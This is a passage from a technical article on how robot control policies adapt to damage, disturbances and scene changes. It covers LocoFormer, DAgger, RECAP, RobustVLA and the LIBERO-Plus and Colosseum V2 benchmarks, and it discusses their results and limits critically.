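The score gives credit for partial progress, so 0.96 doesn't mean that the robot reached its goal in 96% of trials. It also leaves out energy use and how well the robot follows a commanded speed. None of the ten robots had a broken part, so this tests unfamiliar bodies rather than damage. All ten belong to the families that the program generated, although some depart from its rules. The Berkeley Humanoid, for example, has two angled hip joints, while the generated bipeds had at most one.

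In the "no practice" condition, scoring started immediately, but the policy could still adapt during the scored run. This explains why five seconds of practice added so little on average. Most robots were already close to the maximum without it, and TRON1 accounts for about two fifths of the total gain.

These results support long memory less clearly than the averages suggest. The short-memory policy could use only 64 steps, or 1.3 seconds, but it also received a description of the body, so it differed from LocoFormer in more than memory length. It nearly matched LocoFormer on several conventional robots but performed very poorly on TRON1. The recurrent network was trained under the same conditions as LocoFormer, but it scored so low that its training may have failed. A separate test provides better evidence. Liu and colleagues doubled the variation in the physics, and the generated robots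 stayed up longer the more practice time they had.

### A locked knee, shorter legs and stilts

On hardware, the same policy controlled several robots made by Unitree, and the researchers altered some of them on purpose:

| Change | First response | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| One knee of a Go2 locked | Tips forwards | Walks on three legs after 2–3 s |
| Lower legs of a quadruped cut off | Steps in place | Walks after 7–8 s |
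| Go2 walking on its hind legs | Falls | Walks on the third attempt |
| Wheels of a Go2-W disabled | Can't roll | Switches to walking; no time given |
| Stilts on the legs | A few unstable steps | Walks steadily; no time given |

The robot with the locked knee learned to shift its weight back onto the other three legs, although the training set contained no three-legged robots. The quadruped had to swing its thighs much farther when its lower legs were missing. The Go2-W went back to rolling when the researchers re-enabled its wheels, so the policy could also reverse an adaptation.

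These demonstrations have no trial counts, so they don't show how often the policy recovers. The times are also approximate. For the shortened legs, the main text gives seven to eight seconds, but a figure caption gives "tens of seconds". The wheel test may have been closer to a power loss than a mechanical jam, because the researchers disabled the wheels by setting their control gains to zero, which would normally leave them free to turn.

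In *PolyMorph*, Oh, Jeon and colleagues (2026) report trial counts, which LocoFormer lacks, but their policy receives a description of the robot's body. They sent two real quadrupeds along a 50 m outdoor route with slopes, steps and uneven ground, and counted a run as a success only if the robot needed no help. The robots completed all 20 runs on four legs and all 20 on three. One robot also completed nine of ten runs on two legs. The other completed seven of ten in a three-legged arrangement that was not in the training set, and failed when its swinging foot caught on branches or raised edges. The disabled leg stayed attached with its joints locked, whereas the training robots had lost the leg entirely, so PolyMorph tolerated a partly wrong description. However, if a robot broke a leg in the field, someone or something would still need to update the description. Oh and colleagues also report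 that performance drops for bodies whose structure is far outside the training range.

### How general the ability is

Skild AI's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025) calls the LocoFormer results "early sparks of intelligence in the world of atoms" and says artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have to adapt in this way to work reliably in the physical world. The company has a financial interest in that view. Its funding round valued it at more than $14 billion, and its president called this kind of learning essential for building AGI, according to The Robot Report's *Skild AI raises $1.4B to build ‘omni-bodied’ robot brain* (2026).

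The same policy controls a humanoid, a wheeled quadruped and a robot on stilts without retraining, which the specialist controllers in earlier sections can't do. But its only skill is moving the joints to achieve a commanded velocity. Its training did not involve choosing a destination, planning a route or deciding that a task was no longer worth doing.

The hind-leg demonstration is also less surprising than Skild's post suggests, because the policy doesn't seem to have chosen to walk on two legs. The post presents this as an unexpected decision by the model, but according to the paper, the researchers ran the robot as a biped by activating only its rear legs. The improvement over three attempts is still impressive.

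Falling twice before succeeding is acceptable for a small robot on a laboratory floor but would be much worse for a humanoid on a staircase. A robot that can't get up also needs a person to start the next attempt, a problem that *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) addresses. The paper builds on Intelligent Trial and Error, an older method in which a damaged robot tries a few gaits from a library computed beforehand. In the new version, each short trial begins in whatever position the last one left the robot. This version improved the final gait for all three classes of leg damage in the study.

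Many of these tests use robots of around 15 kg, which can avoid falling by taking quick steps. Such steps are less practical for Kyon, the 68 kg quadruped that Gravina and colleagues worked with, because of its weight. They let the policy adjust the robot's stepping rhythm and trained it to infer from recent motion that a motor had lost power. The physical robot coped with sudden power loss while walking, but only on flat ground.

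Humanoids have even less time to adapt. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) found in simulation that a method for correcting individual joints stopped working once a fault was severe enough to upset the humanoid's whole-body balance.

### Correcting an error before it happens

All of these methods wait for a mismatch to appear. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LocoWM*, instead predict the robot's motion and correct it in advance. Their robot is a Go2-W carrying loose objects on a tray. At each step, an ordinary walking policy proposes an action aᵇ. A second network, called a world model, predicts the tilt, rotation and acceleration that would follow. A third network uses this forecast to add a correction aʳ:

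a = aᵇ + aʳ

If the robot is about to accelerate, for example, the correction tilts the tray so that the load doesn't slide.

In simulation, the robot using LocoWM kept its load in 91.1% of trials on slopes, compared with 61.5% for a similar controller that estimated only the current state. On bumps, it did so in 87.5% of trials, compared with 67.7%. The two controllers were nearly equal on rough ground, at 97.8% and 96.2%. Steadying the tray made the robot follow its speed commands less accurately than it did with the original walking policy on three of the four terrains. When Zhao and colleagues pushed the simulated robot, LocoWM also kept the load on the tray more often than the other controllers. On the real robot, a loose bottle stayed on the tray through two pushes, but these were demonstrations.

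LocoWM has a narrower purpose than LocoFormer. Its networks do not change during use, and its main experiments test one undamaged robot on three tasks. Its forecasts are useful only while the body behaves roughly as it did in training.

### From legs to arms

Skild has since applied in-context learning to robot arms. *Introducing S1* (August 2026) describes a model that watches one video of a task and then attempts it, with no change to its weights. On tasks absent from its training data, S1 completed 66% of steps, compared with 9% for a similar model that received written instructions. People stepped in after failures so that the evaluators could grade every step, so the 66% doesn't measure how often S1 finishes whole tasks. If steps succeeded independently, S1 would finish a ten-step task without help about 2% of the time, although it can sometimes retry a failed step.

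S1 learns from a demonstration of the task, while LocoFormer learns from the robot's own motion, so success at one kind of learning is weak evidence of success at the other. In *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model* (Wessling, 2026), Skild's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, says the company's results with broken humanoid limbs came from an earlier model. Skild had not yet scaled S1 to humanoids, and Pathak did not think S1 was quite ready for homes.

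Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment*, come closer to LocoFormer's approach by letting an arm learn from its own failures. They studied two faults that shift each joint by a fixed angle δ. With an actuation bias, the joint goes to the commanded angle plus δ, and the encoder measures the error correctly. With an encoder offset, the joint goes to the same wrong place, but the encoder is wrong by the same amount:

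true angle = command + δ

encoder reading = true angle − δ = command

The command and the reading now agree perfectly, so comparing them reveals nothing. Only the cameras can show that the gripper has missed.

Zhang and colleagues first recorded their policy failing under known shifts. They then corrected the actions in human demonstrations to cancel each shift, and trained the policy to link the failures to the corrections. During use, a small network condenses each failed attempt into a list of numbers that adjusts the policy. Adding the lists from several attempts helps narrow down the shift.

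They tested four tasks that needed precise grasping or insertion, such as putting the cap on a marker. Without a fault, the original policy succeeded 88.8% of the time on average. An actuation bias cut the success rate to 7.5%. Using one failed attempt raised it to 45%, and combining up to six raised it to 72.5%. The method recovered a similar share of the lost performance with encoder offsets, where the evidence had to come from the cameras. The researchers reset the scene after every attempt, so the arm never had to deal with an object it had just dropped.

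## How robot arms recover from slips and mistakes

In a home or a factory, nobody resets the scene after a failed grasp. A cup, for example, may now be lying on its side or rolling towards the edge of the table, and the arm has to continue from there.

An arm bolted to a table can usually pause after a mistake, unlike a falling humanoid. Its harder problem is working out what has happened to the object it is handling and how to fix it. A walking robot's success depends mainly on the state of its own body, which it can measure well. An arm has to get the shirt folded or the plug into the socket, and its joint readings can match its commands perfectly even when it has dropped a cup. It usually has to judge the object's state from camera images, in which its own gripper often hides the part that matters. A half-folded shirt also has no equivalent of the capture point, the spot where a walking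 robot can step to come to a stop, and some mistakes, such as spilling coffee, can't be undone.

Contact is harder to simulate for hands than for feet. A screw held between two rubber fingertips can slip or stay put depending on a fraction of a millimetre and on how far the rubber deforms. Cloth that sticks to itself and liquids that splash are also hard to simulate. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that robots already deliver food and inspect remote infrastructure commercially, while most object-handling tasks remain largely in the lab, with warehouse picking the clearest exception.

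### A hand trained in simulation

In 2019, OpenAI tried to solve the contact problem using only simulation. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* describes a recurrent network that controlled a five-fingered hand. A standard solving algorithm determined which faces of the cube to turn, and the network had to make the turns without dropping the cube.

The team automated the choice of ranges for domain randomisation. Training began with a single set of physical values. The program regularly tested the network at the edge of one range, such as the largest cube or the lowest friction. It widened the range if the network did well there and narrowed it if the network did badly. Training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

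The researchers then disturbed the real hand in ways the simulation had not included. They put a rubber glove on it, tied two of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and prodded the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand could still do most turns with each disturbance, though not as well as usual. The team presented this as a demonstration and did not give success rates for the individual disturbances.

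When nothing disturbed it, the hand succeeded in 60% of attempts when the cube needed 15 turns and in 20% when it needed 26, the hardest case. Each figure comes from only ten trials. Dropping the cube counted as a failure. The network could have continued if someone had put the cube back, but the hand was fixed in place and couldn't fetch it. A rigid cube is much easier to simulate than a basket of laundry, and most recent work on arms starts from recordings of people rather than simulation.

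### Copying people

In imitation learning, a person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and the person's commands. A network then learns to predict the commands from the images and joint positions. This method needs no simulator or reward.

The network is often a vision-language-action model (VLA). NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* describes a VLA as a vision-language model, trained on images and text, that is then adapted to produce robot actions. This is meant to let the robot use what the model learned about things like cups and shirts before it controlled an arm.

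*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical example from the American company Physical Intelligence. The model receives images from three cameras, the positions of two arms and an instruction such as "make me an espresso". A language model with four billion parameters first writes the next sub-task, such as "pick up the coffee cup". A smaller network of 860 million parameters then produces 50 joint and gripper positions per second for the next stretch of motion. If the robot drops the cup, the model can in principle write the same sub-task again.

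The smaller network uses flow matching, which turns random noise into an action. During training, the computer mixes a recorded action A₁ with noise A₀:

A_τ = τA₁ + (1 − τ)A₀

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded action). The network learns which way to move from any mixture of the two towards the action. This helps because people do the same job in different ways. If half the demonstrators reach round a bottle to the left and half to the right, a network that predicts the average will hit the bottle, whereas a flow-matching network can produce a path around one side.

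### How small mistakes compound

Physical Intelligence says the main weakness of this approach is that small mistakes can lead to bigger ones. Like any model, the copied policy makes small mistakes, such as putting the gripper slightly in the wrong place. Each one leaves the robot in a situation a little different from those in the recordings, where a bigger mistake is more likely. The recordings show few ways to recover because the demonstrators were good at the task and rarely got into such situations.

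A simple calculation gives the size of the problem. Suppose a task takes T decisions, and in the situations that the expert reaches, the policy makes a mistake with probability ε. Assume the worst about what follows, namely that after one mistake the policy is lost and gets every remaining decision wrong. A first mistake at step t then costs T − t + 1 mistakes in total, and its probability is at most ε. Adding up over all steps gives

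ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

Researchers usually quote the simpler, looser bound εT². With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the sum comes to about 5 expected mistakes and the bound to 10. About 90% of runs contain no mistakes (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905), and the others average about 50 each.

Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works in rounds:

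1. The policy controls the robot, mistakes included.
2. The expert labels each situation that came up with the action they would have taken.
3. The computer adds these labels to the earlier data and retrains the policy.

The expected number of extra mistakes then grows only as εT, which is 0.1 in the example, or one extra mistake in every ten runs. Doubling the length of the task raises the bound for plain copying from 10 to 40 and DAgger's from 0.1 to 0.2.

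In the bound for plain copying, ε is the error rate in situations the expert reaches, but in the DAgger bound it is the error rate in situations the policy itself reaches, which include awkward ones and are probably harder. If ε were ten times higher there, the DAgger bound would be 1 instead of 0.1. The DAgger bound also assumes enough rounds of labelling and an expert who labels correctly.

Another assumption is that the expert could recover easily from a mistake. Ross and colleagues write the bound as uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the robot drops a sponge, u is small, but dropping an egg ruins the rest of the task, so u is close to T and DAgger's bound is no better than the one for plain copying.

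Both formulas give upper limits, and robots often do better than this on real tasks. For example, a gripper that closes slightly off-centre may still pull the object into place. Copied policies can therefore work very well, even over long tasks, as long as nothing disturbs the robot.

### Recording recoveries and corrections

The most direct remedy is to record people recovering from mistakes. A demonstrator deliberately starts with the gripper in the wrong place, or with the object fallen over, and shows how to continue. *mimic-one* (2025), which covers tasks such as precise insertion with a robot hand, did this systematically. The team identified how its policies failed and collected demonstrations of self-correction for those failures. The team reports that this data was vital for robustness and that the resulting policies recover from failed grasps.

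This approach relies on people guessing, or finding out, which mistakes the robot will make. DAgger finds them automatically, but its labelling step is difficult for an arm because few people could look at a photograph of a half-folded shirt and name the right position for each of 12 joints. In practice, an expert watches the robot and takes over when something goes wrong, and the computer records what the expert does.

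Amin and colleagues use this variant but acknowledge that taking over is disruptive, that even experts do it inconsistently, and that it does little to make the robot faster. They use it to fix large mistakes and don't expect the ideal labels that the theory assumes. The expert also labels only the moments after taking over, so the εT bound doesn't strictly apply.

Robots may also learn about mishaps from ordinary video. A world-action model starts from a network that has learned, usually from video, to predict how a scene will change, and adapts it to produce actions. The video-generation company Runway released one called Praxis-1 on 30 September 2026, with weights anyone can download. Runway says the model learns from large-scale video how objects behave and how tasks unfold. A network that has seen many things slip and fall might be better at picking up an object it has dropped. But Runway's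 product page gives no figures for recovery after a drop, and the model still needs fine-tuning for each new kind of robot.

### Long and short action sequences

Most vision-language-action models (VLAs) output a sequence of actions, often called an action chunk, each time they process an image. Making an espresso in 200 seconds at 50 commands per second takes 10,000 commands. A model that plans one second at a time makes only 200 decisions, so it has fewer chances to drift away from the situations recorded in its training data, though each decision is harder to get right.

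Planning a sequence of actions also makes the motion smoother, because one plan covers the whole movement. A policy that chooses each action separately may switch between going left and right round the bottle. It may also copy a demonstrator's pause and then stay still, because nothing in the image during the pause shows when to start moving again.

Carrying out a long sequence of commands slows the arm's reaction. If the arm carries out all 50 commands before it uses a new image, it won't respond to a knock for up to a second, and for half a second on average. A cup sliding at 20 cm/s moves 10 cm in half a second, so the gripper misses it. If the arm carries out only ten commands before replanning, the average delay is 0.1 s and the cup moves 2 cm, which many grippers could tolerate. Both delays exclude the time needed to compute the next sequence. *Habilis-β* (2026), a VLA from the company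 Tommoro Robotics, also links shorter sequences to faster reaction and high-frequency control.

A common compromise is to plan long sequences of actions but replan from a new image before each one is finished, as in model predictive control. Successive plans may disagree, which makes the arm jerk. Blending the old plan with the new one smooths the motion, but it also weakens the correction after a knock, because the old plan is aimed at where the cup used to be.

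### Giving way on contact

Between camera images, the arm can still respond to force. A compliant arm behaves like a soft spring around its target position, so a position error produces only a small force. Suppose a peg is 2 mm off target and hits the rim of its hole. An arm with a stiffness of 5,000 N/m presses sideways with 10 N and may jam the peg, while an arm at 200 N/m presses with only 0.4 N. But the softer arm sags 5 cm under a 1 kg load unless its controller compensates, which requires some measure of the force.

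Touch sensors are the obvious way for a robot arm to measure force, but an interviewee in Scientific American calls touch technology much worse, more expensive and more delicate than cameras. Physical Intelligence and Sunday Robotics rely on cameras near the fingers instead. When a knife presses peanut butter onto bread, the camera shows the knife dipping and the bread squashing, and the policy can estimate the force from that. This may be enough for spreading, but the contact has to be visible to the camera, and the policy can't update its estimate faster than it processes images.

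Xing, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, estimate the force at each wrist of a Unitree G1 humanoid from its arm joints. A physical model predicts how the arm's momentum should change under its own torques, and any difference suggests an outside force. A network trained in simulation then corrects the errors that the model makes repeatedly. The controller moves the wrist's target accordingly:

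p′ = p + (f̂ + f*)/K

Here p is the original target, f̂ the estimated force the object exerts on the hand, f* the force the hand should apply, and K a stiffness of 200 N/m. When the two forces cancel, the target stays at p. If the hand should apply no force but a box pushes on it with 10 N, the target moves back by 5 cm.

On the real robot, the typical error in the force estimate was about 1 to 2 N for loads of up to 20 N, depending on the direction, and 12 N for a 50 N load. In one comparison, the robot lifted the same foam box with and without force feedback, but squashed it less with the feedback on.

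Xing and colleagues also trained a policy by imitation to squat, pick up a box and carry it, with FORGE moving the body. They ran 20 trials with each load:

| Load | Successes (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Empty box | 20 |
| 0.5 kg | 20 |
| 1 kg | 18 |
| 2 kg | 18 |

This is a reliable result for a humanoid, but it is weak evidence that the robot can handle unexpected loads, because the training data included 80 demonstrations with each of the four loads. The trials had no comparison without force feedback, so they don't show how much force feedback contributed. With 20 trials per load, the difference between 20 and 18 successes may be chance. In separate hardware tests, the robot recovered from a 30 N push on the wrist and from someone dragging its body 50 cm, but Xing and colleagues show only representative runs.

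### Practising on the real task

A policy that only copies people rarely does better than they do and doesn't learn from its own failures, but reinforcement learning can use those failures to improve it. Robot arms have to do more of this practice on real hardware than walking robots do, because things like shirts and coffee are hard to simulate well.

Amin and colleagues' method, RECAP, begins with a VLA trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The robot attempts a task many times, with an expert sometimes taking over, and people record whether each attempt succeeded. A second network then learns to estimate from the images how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for attempts that end in failure. Its output V is the negative of the estimated number of steps, so V = −600 means about 600 steps remain.

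The computer uses V to judge each stretch of N steps:

A = −N + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose the robot is expected to need 600 more steps. If it is expected to need 500 more after taking 50, the advantage is A = −50 − 500 + 600 = 50, and it has progressed faster than expected. If a sleeve slips during those 50 steps and the estimate rises to 700, A = −50 − 700 + 600 = −150. PPO uses the same advantage to train walking policies, but RECAP uses it to label each action "positive" or "negative", depending on whether A exceeds a threshold for the task. It then trains the VLA to produce actions that match a given label. When the robot is operating, the VLA is always given the "positive" label.

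The failed attempts therefore stay in the training data as examples of bad actions. They also show situations created by the robot's own mistakes, which plain copying lacks, and the labels mark which recoveries worked. Expert corrections always count as positive. In a test on folding T-shirts and shorts, RECAP completed far more items per hour than PPO or another established method trained on the same data.

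Practice roughly halved the robot's failure rate at making espresso and folding a wide range of laundry, and more than doubled the number of these tasks it completed per hour. Its success rate exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

A narrower test gives the clearest evidence that practice can remove a particular mistake. The robot had to fold one orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which its policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no expert corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

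These experiments measure how often and how fast the robot finishes its task, without anyone deliberately disturbing the objects. Long runs must still include many small slips, so they are good indirect evidence of recovery. Most failures in box assembly came from running out of time, which is consistent with a robot that keeps trying but recovers slowly. The method also depends heavily on people to judge outcomes, reset scenes and step in. The robot finds new solutions mainly through random variation in its own actions or through the expert, so it may never find a recovery very different from what it already does. *ExToken* (2026) is a later attempt to make this exploration more structured.

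The π∗0.6 results came from a separate specialist model for each task. Physical Intelligence's next model, π0.7, matches them with a single network, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Its training data also includes slow and failed attempts, tagged by quality. This makes practice more efficient, since one model can learn from many robots' mistakes.

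### Training against disturbances

Practice on a real robot is expensive, so some researchers try to make VLAs more robust using only the recordings they already have. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) first measured how fragile existing models are. They tested them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 17 kinds of disturbance to the camera images, instructions, surroundings and motor commands.

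Errors in the motor commands lowered success rates the most. Physical Intelligence's earlier model π0 succeeded 96% of the time when undisturbed. Random errors of 2.5% of the largest allowed command cut this to 52.4%, and errors of 5% cut it to zero. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to compounding error, since one wrong movement takes the arm outside its training data. However, π0 succeeded 31.4% of the time in another of their tests with a nominally higher noise setting, so the exact thresholds probably depend on the type of noise.

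RobustVLA trains a model to withstand these disturbances in two ways. For motor commands, the computer searches for the small error that the model handles worst and trains on it along with the original recording. For images and instructions, the model has to produce the same action whether or not the input is disturbed. At each training step n, the computer chooses the type of disturbance i with the highest score:

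score = rᵢ + α√(log n / nᵢ)

Here rᵢ is how much disturbance i currently increases the model's error, nᵢ is how often the computer has already chosen it, and α sets the weight of the second term. That term makes the computer occasionally return to types it has rarely chosen.

This choice matters more than it may seem. Training π0 on randomly chosen input disturbances gave an average success rate of 61.8%, slightly worse than leaving it alone. The full method reached 76.6% and hardly affected performance without disturbances (95.5%). The gains differed widely between types, as these averages from the published scores show:

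| Disturbance | π0 (%) | RobustVLA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images (6 types) | 62.6 | 90.0 |
| Instructions (3 types) | 80.9 | 88.5 |
| Extra objects and lighting (2 types) | 93.7 | 94.9 |
| Motor commands (5 types) | 44.5 | 53.3 |
| External force (1 type) | 37.1 | 40.8 |
| All 17 types | 62.6 | 76.6 |

The gain on camera images was large partly because training appears to have used the same types of image disturbance as the test. Training did not include the external force, a 200 N shove lasting a few time steps, and the gain there was less than four percentage points. We would expect this from the theory of compounding error. A computer can add noise to a recorded image and keep the recorded action as the right answer, but it can't work out from a recording what the scene would have looked like after a shove or what the expert would have done next.

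On a real Fairino FR5 arm, the benefits were larger. Guo and colleagues trained on 25 demonstrations for each of four tasks, such as putting bread on a plate. All the methods succeeded every time without disturbances, but when disturbances were added, RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative. Much of this advantage comes from the small amount of training data. On the one task they studied further, increasing the number of demonstrations from 25 to 100 raised π0's success rate from 37.5% to 65%, and RobustVLA's from 92.5% to 95%.

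The real-world disturbances included changed lighting, extra objects, miscalibrated motors, interference on the control line and garbled speech. Guo and colleagues left out external forces because these could have damaged the robot, so the small improvement in simulation is their only evidence on how RobustVLA performs when the robot is pushed.

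## What happens when the scene, camera or objects change

A robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model (VLA) can go from succeeding nearly every time to failing most of the time after someone turns the camera a few degrees or moves a bowl to the other side of the table. These changes are called distribution shifts. Many robot arm benchmarks leave them out because they test a policy in nearly the same scenes it was trained on.

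### How a fixed scene rewards shortcuts

Suppose a policy learns to pick up a bowl that is never more than 1 cm from its usual spot x̄. Training could produce any mixture of two strategies: finding the bowl's true position x in the image, and simply going to the usual spot. If w is the weight on the first strategy, the gripper goes to

x̂ = wx + (1 − w)x̄

and misses by (1 − w) × |x − x̄|. With w = 0 the policy makes no use of where the bowl is, yet it misses by at most 1 cm, and a gripper with 2 cm to spare succeeds every time. If someone moves the bowl 10 cm, the same policy misses by 10 cm. The benchmark would have given it the same score as a policy with w = 1.

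Researchers call this shortcut learning. The network relies on something that accompanies the right action in the training data but isn't the reason the action is right. A fixed camera allows a similar shortcut, because the policy can learn a fixed conversion from image positions to table positions. If a camera 1 m away turns by 5°, that conversion is off by about 9 cm. Instructions can also become redundant if, for example, a certain arrangement of groceries always comes with the instruction to pick up the soup, because the policy can then choose the action from the picture alone.

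### Seven changes to a familiar benchmark

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, looked for such shortcuts in ten publicly available models and variants. They started from LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks that the RobustVLA team also used, and changed one thing at a time:

- **Camera:** the outside camera moves up to twice as far away, shifts round the scene, or turns by 2° to 10°.
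- **Starting pose:** the arm begins with different joint angles.
- **Layout:** extra objects appear, or the target object moves or turns.
- **Instruction:** a language model rewrites it, for example by adding chatter or describing the object indirectly.
- **Lighting:** the brightness, colour, direction or shadows change.
- **Background:** the walls or table get new textures.
- **Image noise:** the pictures become blurred or distorted.

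The finished benchmark has 10,030 tasks. It splits the seven changes into 21 narrower types and sorts the tasks into five difficulty levels based on how well four of the models did on them.

The paper's best-known result, a fall in success rate from 95% to below 30% when the camera or starting pose changes, describes the worst cases. Physical Intelligence's π0 dropped from 94.2% to 15.8% with a changed camera and to 6.6% with a changed starting pose. It was the only model to start that high and fall below 30% on both. OpenVLA-OFT dropped from 97.1% to 59.7% with a changed camera and to 37.2% with a changed starting pose. Of the ten models, six fell below 30% after camera changes and three after changes in starting pose.

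A wrist camera made a large difference. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without one succeeded in only 16.8% of trials when the outside camera moved. The wrist camera travels with the gripper, so moving the outside camera didn't affect its view. This explains part of the apparent robustness of the version with a wrist camera. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the images from every camera, success fell almost to zero. When they blacked out only the outside camera, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials.

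The most direct evidence of a positional shortcut came from testing two kinds of layout change separately. Several models performed well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target itself moved. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised where the target usually was. The bowl example fits that explanation, but a model might also locate the moved object correctly and fail because no recorded movement in its training data reaches it.

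Changes also did more damage together than their separate effects would suggest. Let s₀ be the success rate with no change, s₁ and s₂ the rates with one change each, and s₁₂ the rate with both. If the effects were independent, then

s₁₂/s₀ = (s₁/s₀) × (s₂/s₀)

so a change that leaves half the successes and one that leaves four fifths would together leave 40%. For OpenVLA-OFT, over 2,000 trials per condition, the combined result was consistently lower than this. A robot in a new kitchen meets a new camera view, new lighting and a new layout all at once, so tests of single changes probably overstate how well it would do there.

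### Whether the models used the instruction

Rewriting the instruction did less harm than most other changes, but Fei and colleagues suspected that the models understood language poorly and ran two further tests.

OpenVLA-OFT's success rate hardly changed with a blank instruction on the group of tasks that involve picking out different objects. It fell substantially only on the long tasks with several steps. In a second test, the scene stayed the same but the instruction changed from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, which was also there. Success fell almost to zero, and recordings showed that the arm usually still reached for the soup.

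The second test, with the tomato sauce, is more informative because the arm had a clear instruction and did something else. When the instruction is blank, doing the usual task is a reasonable default.

However, rewording the instructions cut π0's success rate from 94.2% to 61.0% and that of OpenVLA, an older model, from 76.5% to 26.8%. Wording therefore affects these models, and the paper's summary overstates the result when it says that models tend to ignore instructions completely. The two models seem to react to unfamiliar wording without following what it means.

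### A year later

Scores on LIBERO-Plus have since risen a lot. *From Pixels to Actions* (Fan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the highest, for a model called NEO-VLA. Most VLAs pass each image through a separately trained vision network and use only its final output. NEO-VLA instead feeds small image patches directly into the main network along with the words of the instruction, and the part that produces actions can use early layers as well as late ones. The idea is that early layers still hold details such as edges and exact positions.

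The table gives success rates in percent, with π0 and OpenVLA-OFT as Fei and colleagues measured them in 2025:

| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | NEO-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 13.8 | 56.4 | 78.4 | 94.5 |
| Starting pose | 6.0 | 31.9 | 73.6 | 72.6 |
| Instruction | 58.8 | 79.5 | 80.8 | 91.7 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 88.7 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| Background | 81.4 | 93.3 | 94.1 | 96.6 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 96.9 |
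| Layout | 68.9 | 74.2 | 84.5 | 82.4 |
| All tasks | 53.6 | 69.6 | 84.4 | 89.7 |

Sensitivity to camera changes, the most striking finding of 2025, has nearly disappeared in the best models. Their performance now drops mostly when the starting pose or layout changes, because the robot then has to move differently as well as recognise the scene. Fan and colleagues caution that the teams behind such scores used different training data and test set-ups. NEO-VLA also receives numbers describing each camera's lens and orientation, which might explain part of its 94.5% score.

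NEO-VLA did much worse on parts of a related benchmark, LIBERO-Pro. It scored 98.0% with reworded instructions and 84.3% with objects that looked different, but only 3.0% when objects changed position and 6.3% when the task itself changed. π0.5 scored 20.8% and 0.8% on those last two tests. The layout score on LIBERO-Plus was much higher, at 82.4%, probably in part because that category includes tasks that only add extra objects, which a model can pass while still going to the usual place.

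Fan and colleagues also tried three tasks on a real arm, such as balancing a tennis ball on a can, with 20 trials each. NEO-VLA succeeded in 12, 17 and 13 trials, and π0.5 succeeded in 10, 14 and 13. Half of the trials used conditions outside the training data, but the paper reports only the combined counts, so the results don't show how much the changed conditions hurt performance.

### A small policy and a large one under the same changes

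LIBERO-Plus compares models that different teams trained in different ways. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) instead trained two policies on the same demonstrations, 100 for each of 28 simulated one-arm and two-arm tasks. ACT is a small model that learned only from these demonstrations, while π0.5 had extensive earlier training on robot data and on images and text from the web. The benchmark has 19 test conditions, 18 with a single change each and one with all the changes together.

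ACT did better in unchanged scenes, succeeding in 29.2% of trials with one arm and 44.5% with two, compared with 21.2% and 12.6% for π0.5. But changes in appearance hurt ACT more, lowering its success rate by about 29% on average, compared with 8 to 10% for π0.5. The paper mixes drops in percentage points with drops relative to the original rate, so these figures are only rough, but π0.5 probably lost less on either reading. A policy's success rate in familiar scenes is therefore a poor guide to how well it will handle changes in appearance, such as a new tablecloth.

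ACT barely reacted to changes in its instruction, and Morgan and colleagues suspect that it ignored the text. The success rate of the two-armed π0.5 fell by 64% of its original value when the instruction was paraphrased, 72% when there was no instruction, 88% when the instruction belonged to another task, and 91% when it consisted of random words. A paraphrase did almost as much harm as no instruction, so after this training the model depended on exact wording. A large drop is expected when the instruction belongs to another task, because a robot that obeys it should fail the original one.

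Starting objects in random positions lowered the performance of both ACT and π0.5. The drop was especially large with two arms, at 41% for ACT and 51% for π0.5. This agrees with the results on LIBERO-Pro.

Morgan and colleagues then repeated five tasks on a real arm with ACT under seven conditions, with 20 trials per combination. The simulation results accounted for about half of the variation in the real success rates (R² = 0.49). They were better at predicting how much a change would lower performance relative to normal conditions, with an average error of 12.3 percentage points. The simulator handles only rigid objects, so the results don't cover cloth.

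### Where long tasks break down

A single success rate doesn't show when in a task the robot failed. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split household tasks such as washing lettuce into two or three milestones, which the simulator checks automatically. They tested NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 model on four tasks that it could already do reasonably well. They ran each of 80 starting situations once normally and then under 12 altered conditions, keeping the objects, positions and random seed the same, for 1,040 runs in total.

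Pairing the runs reveals changes that the average conceals. The drop in success rate is

ΔSR = (N_lost − N_gained) / N

where N_lost counts runs that succeeded normally but failed after the change, and N_gained counts the reverse. When the outside camera turned by up to 2°, the success rate didn't change at all, yet eight of the 80 outcomes did, four in each direction. The gains don't mean that turning the camera helps. More likely, some of these runs were so finely balanced that any small difference could tip them.

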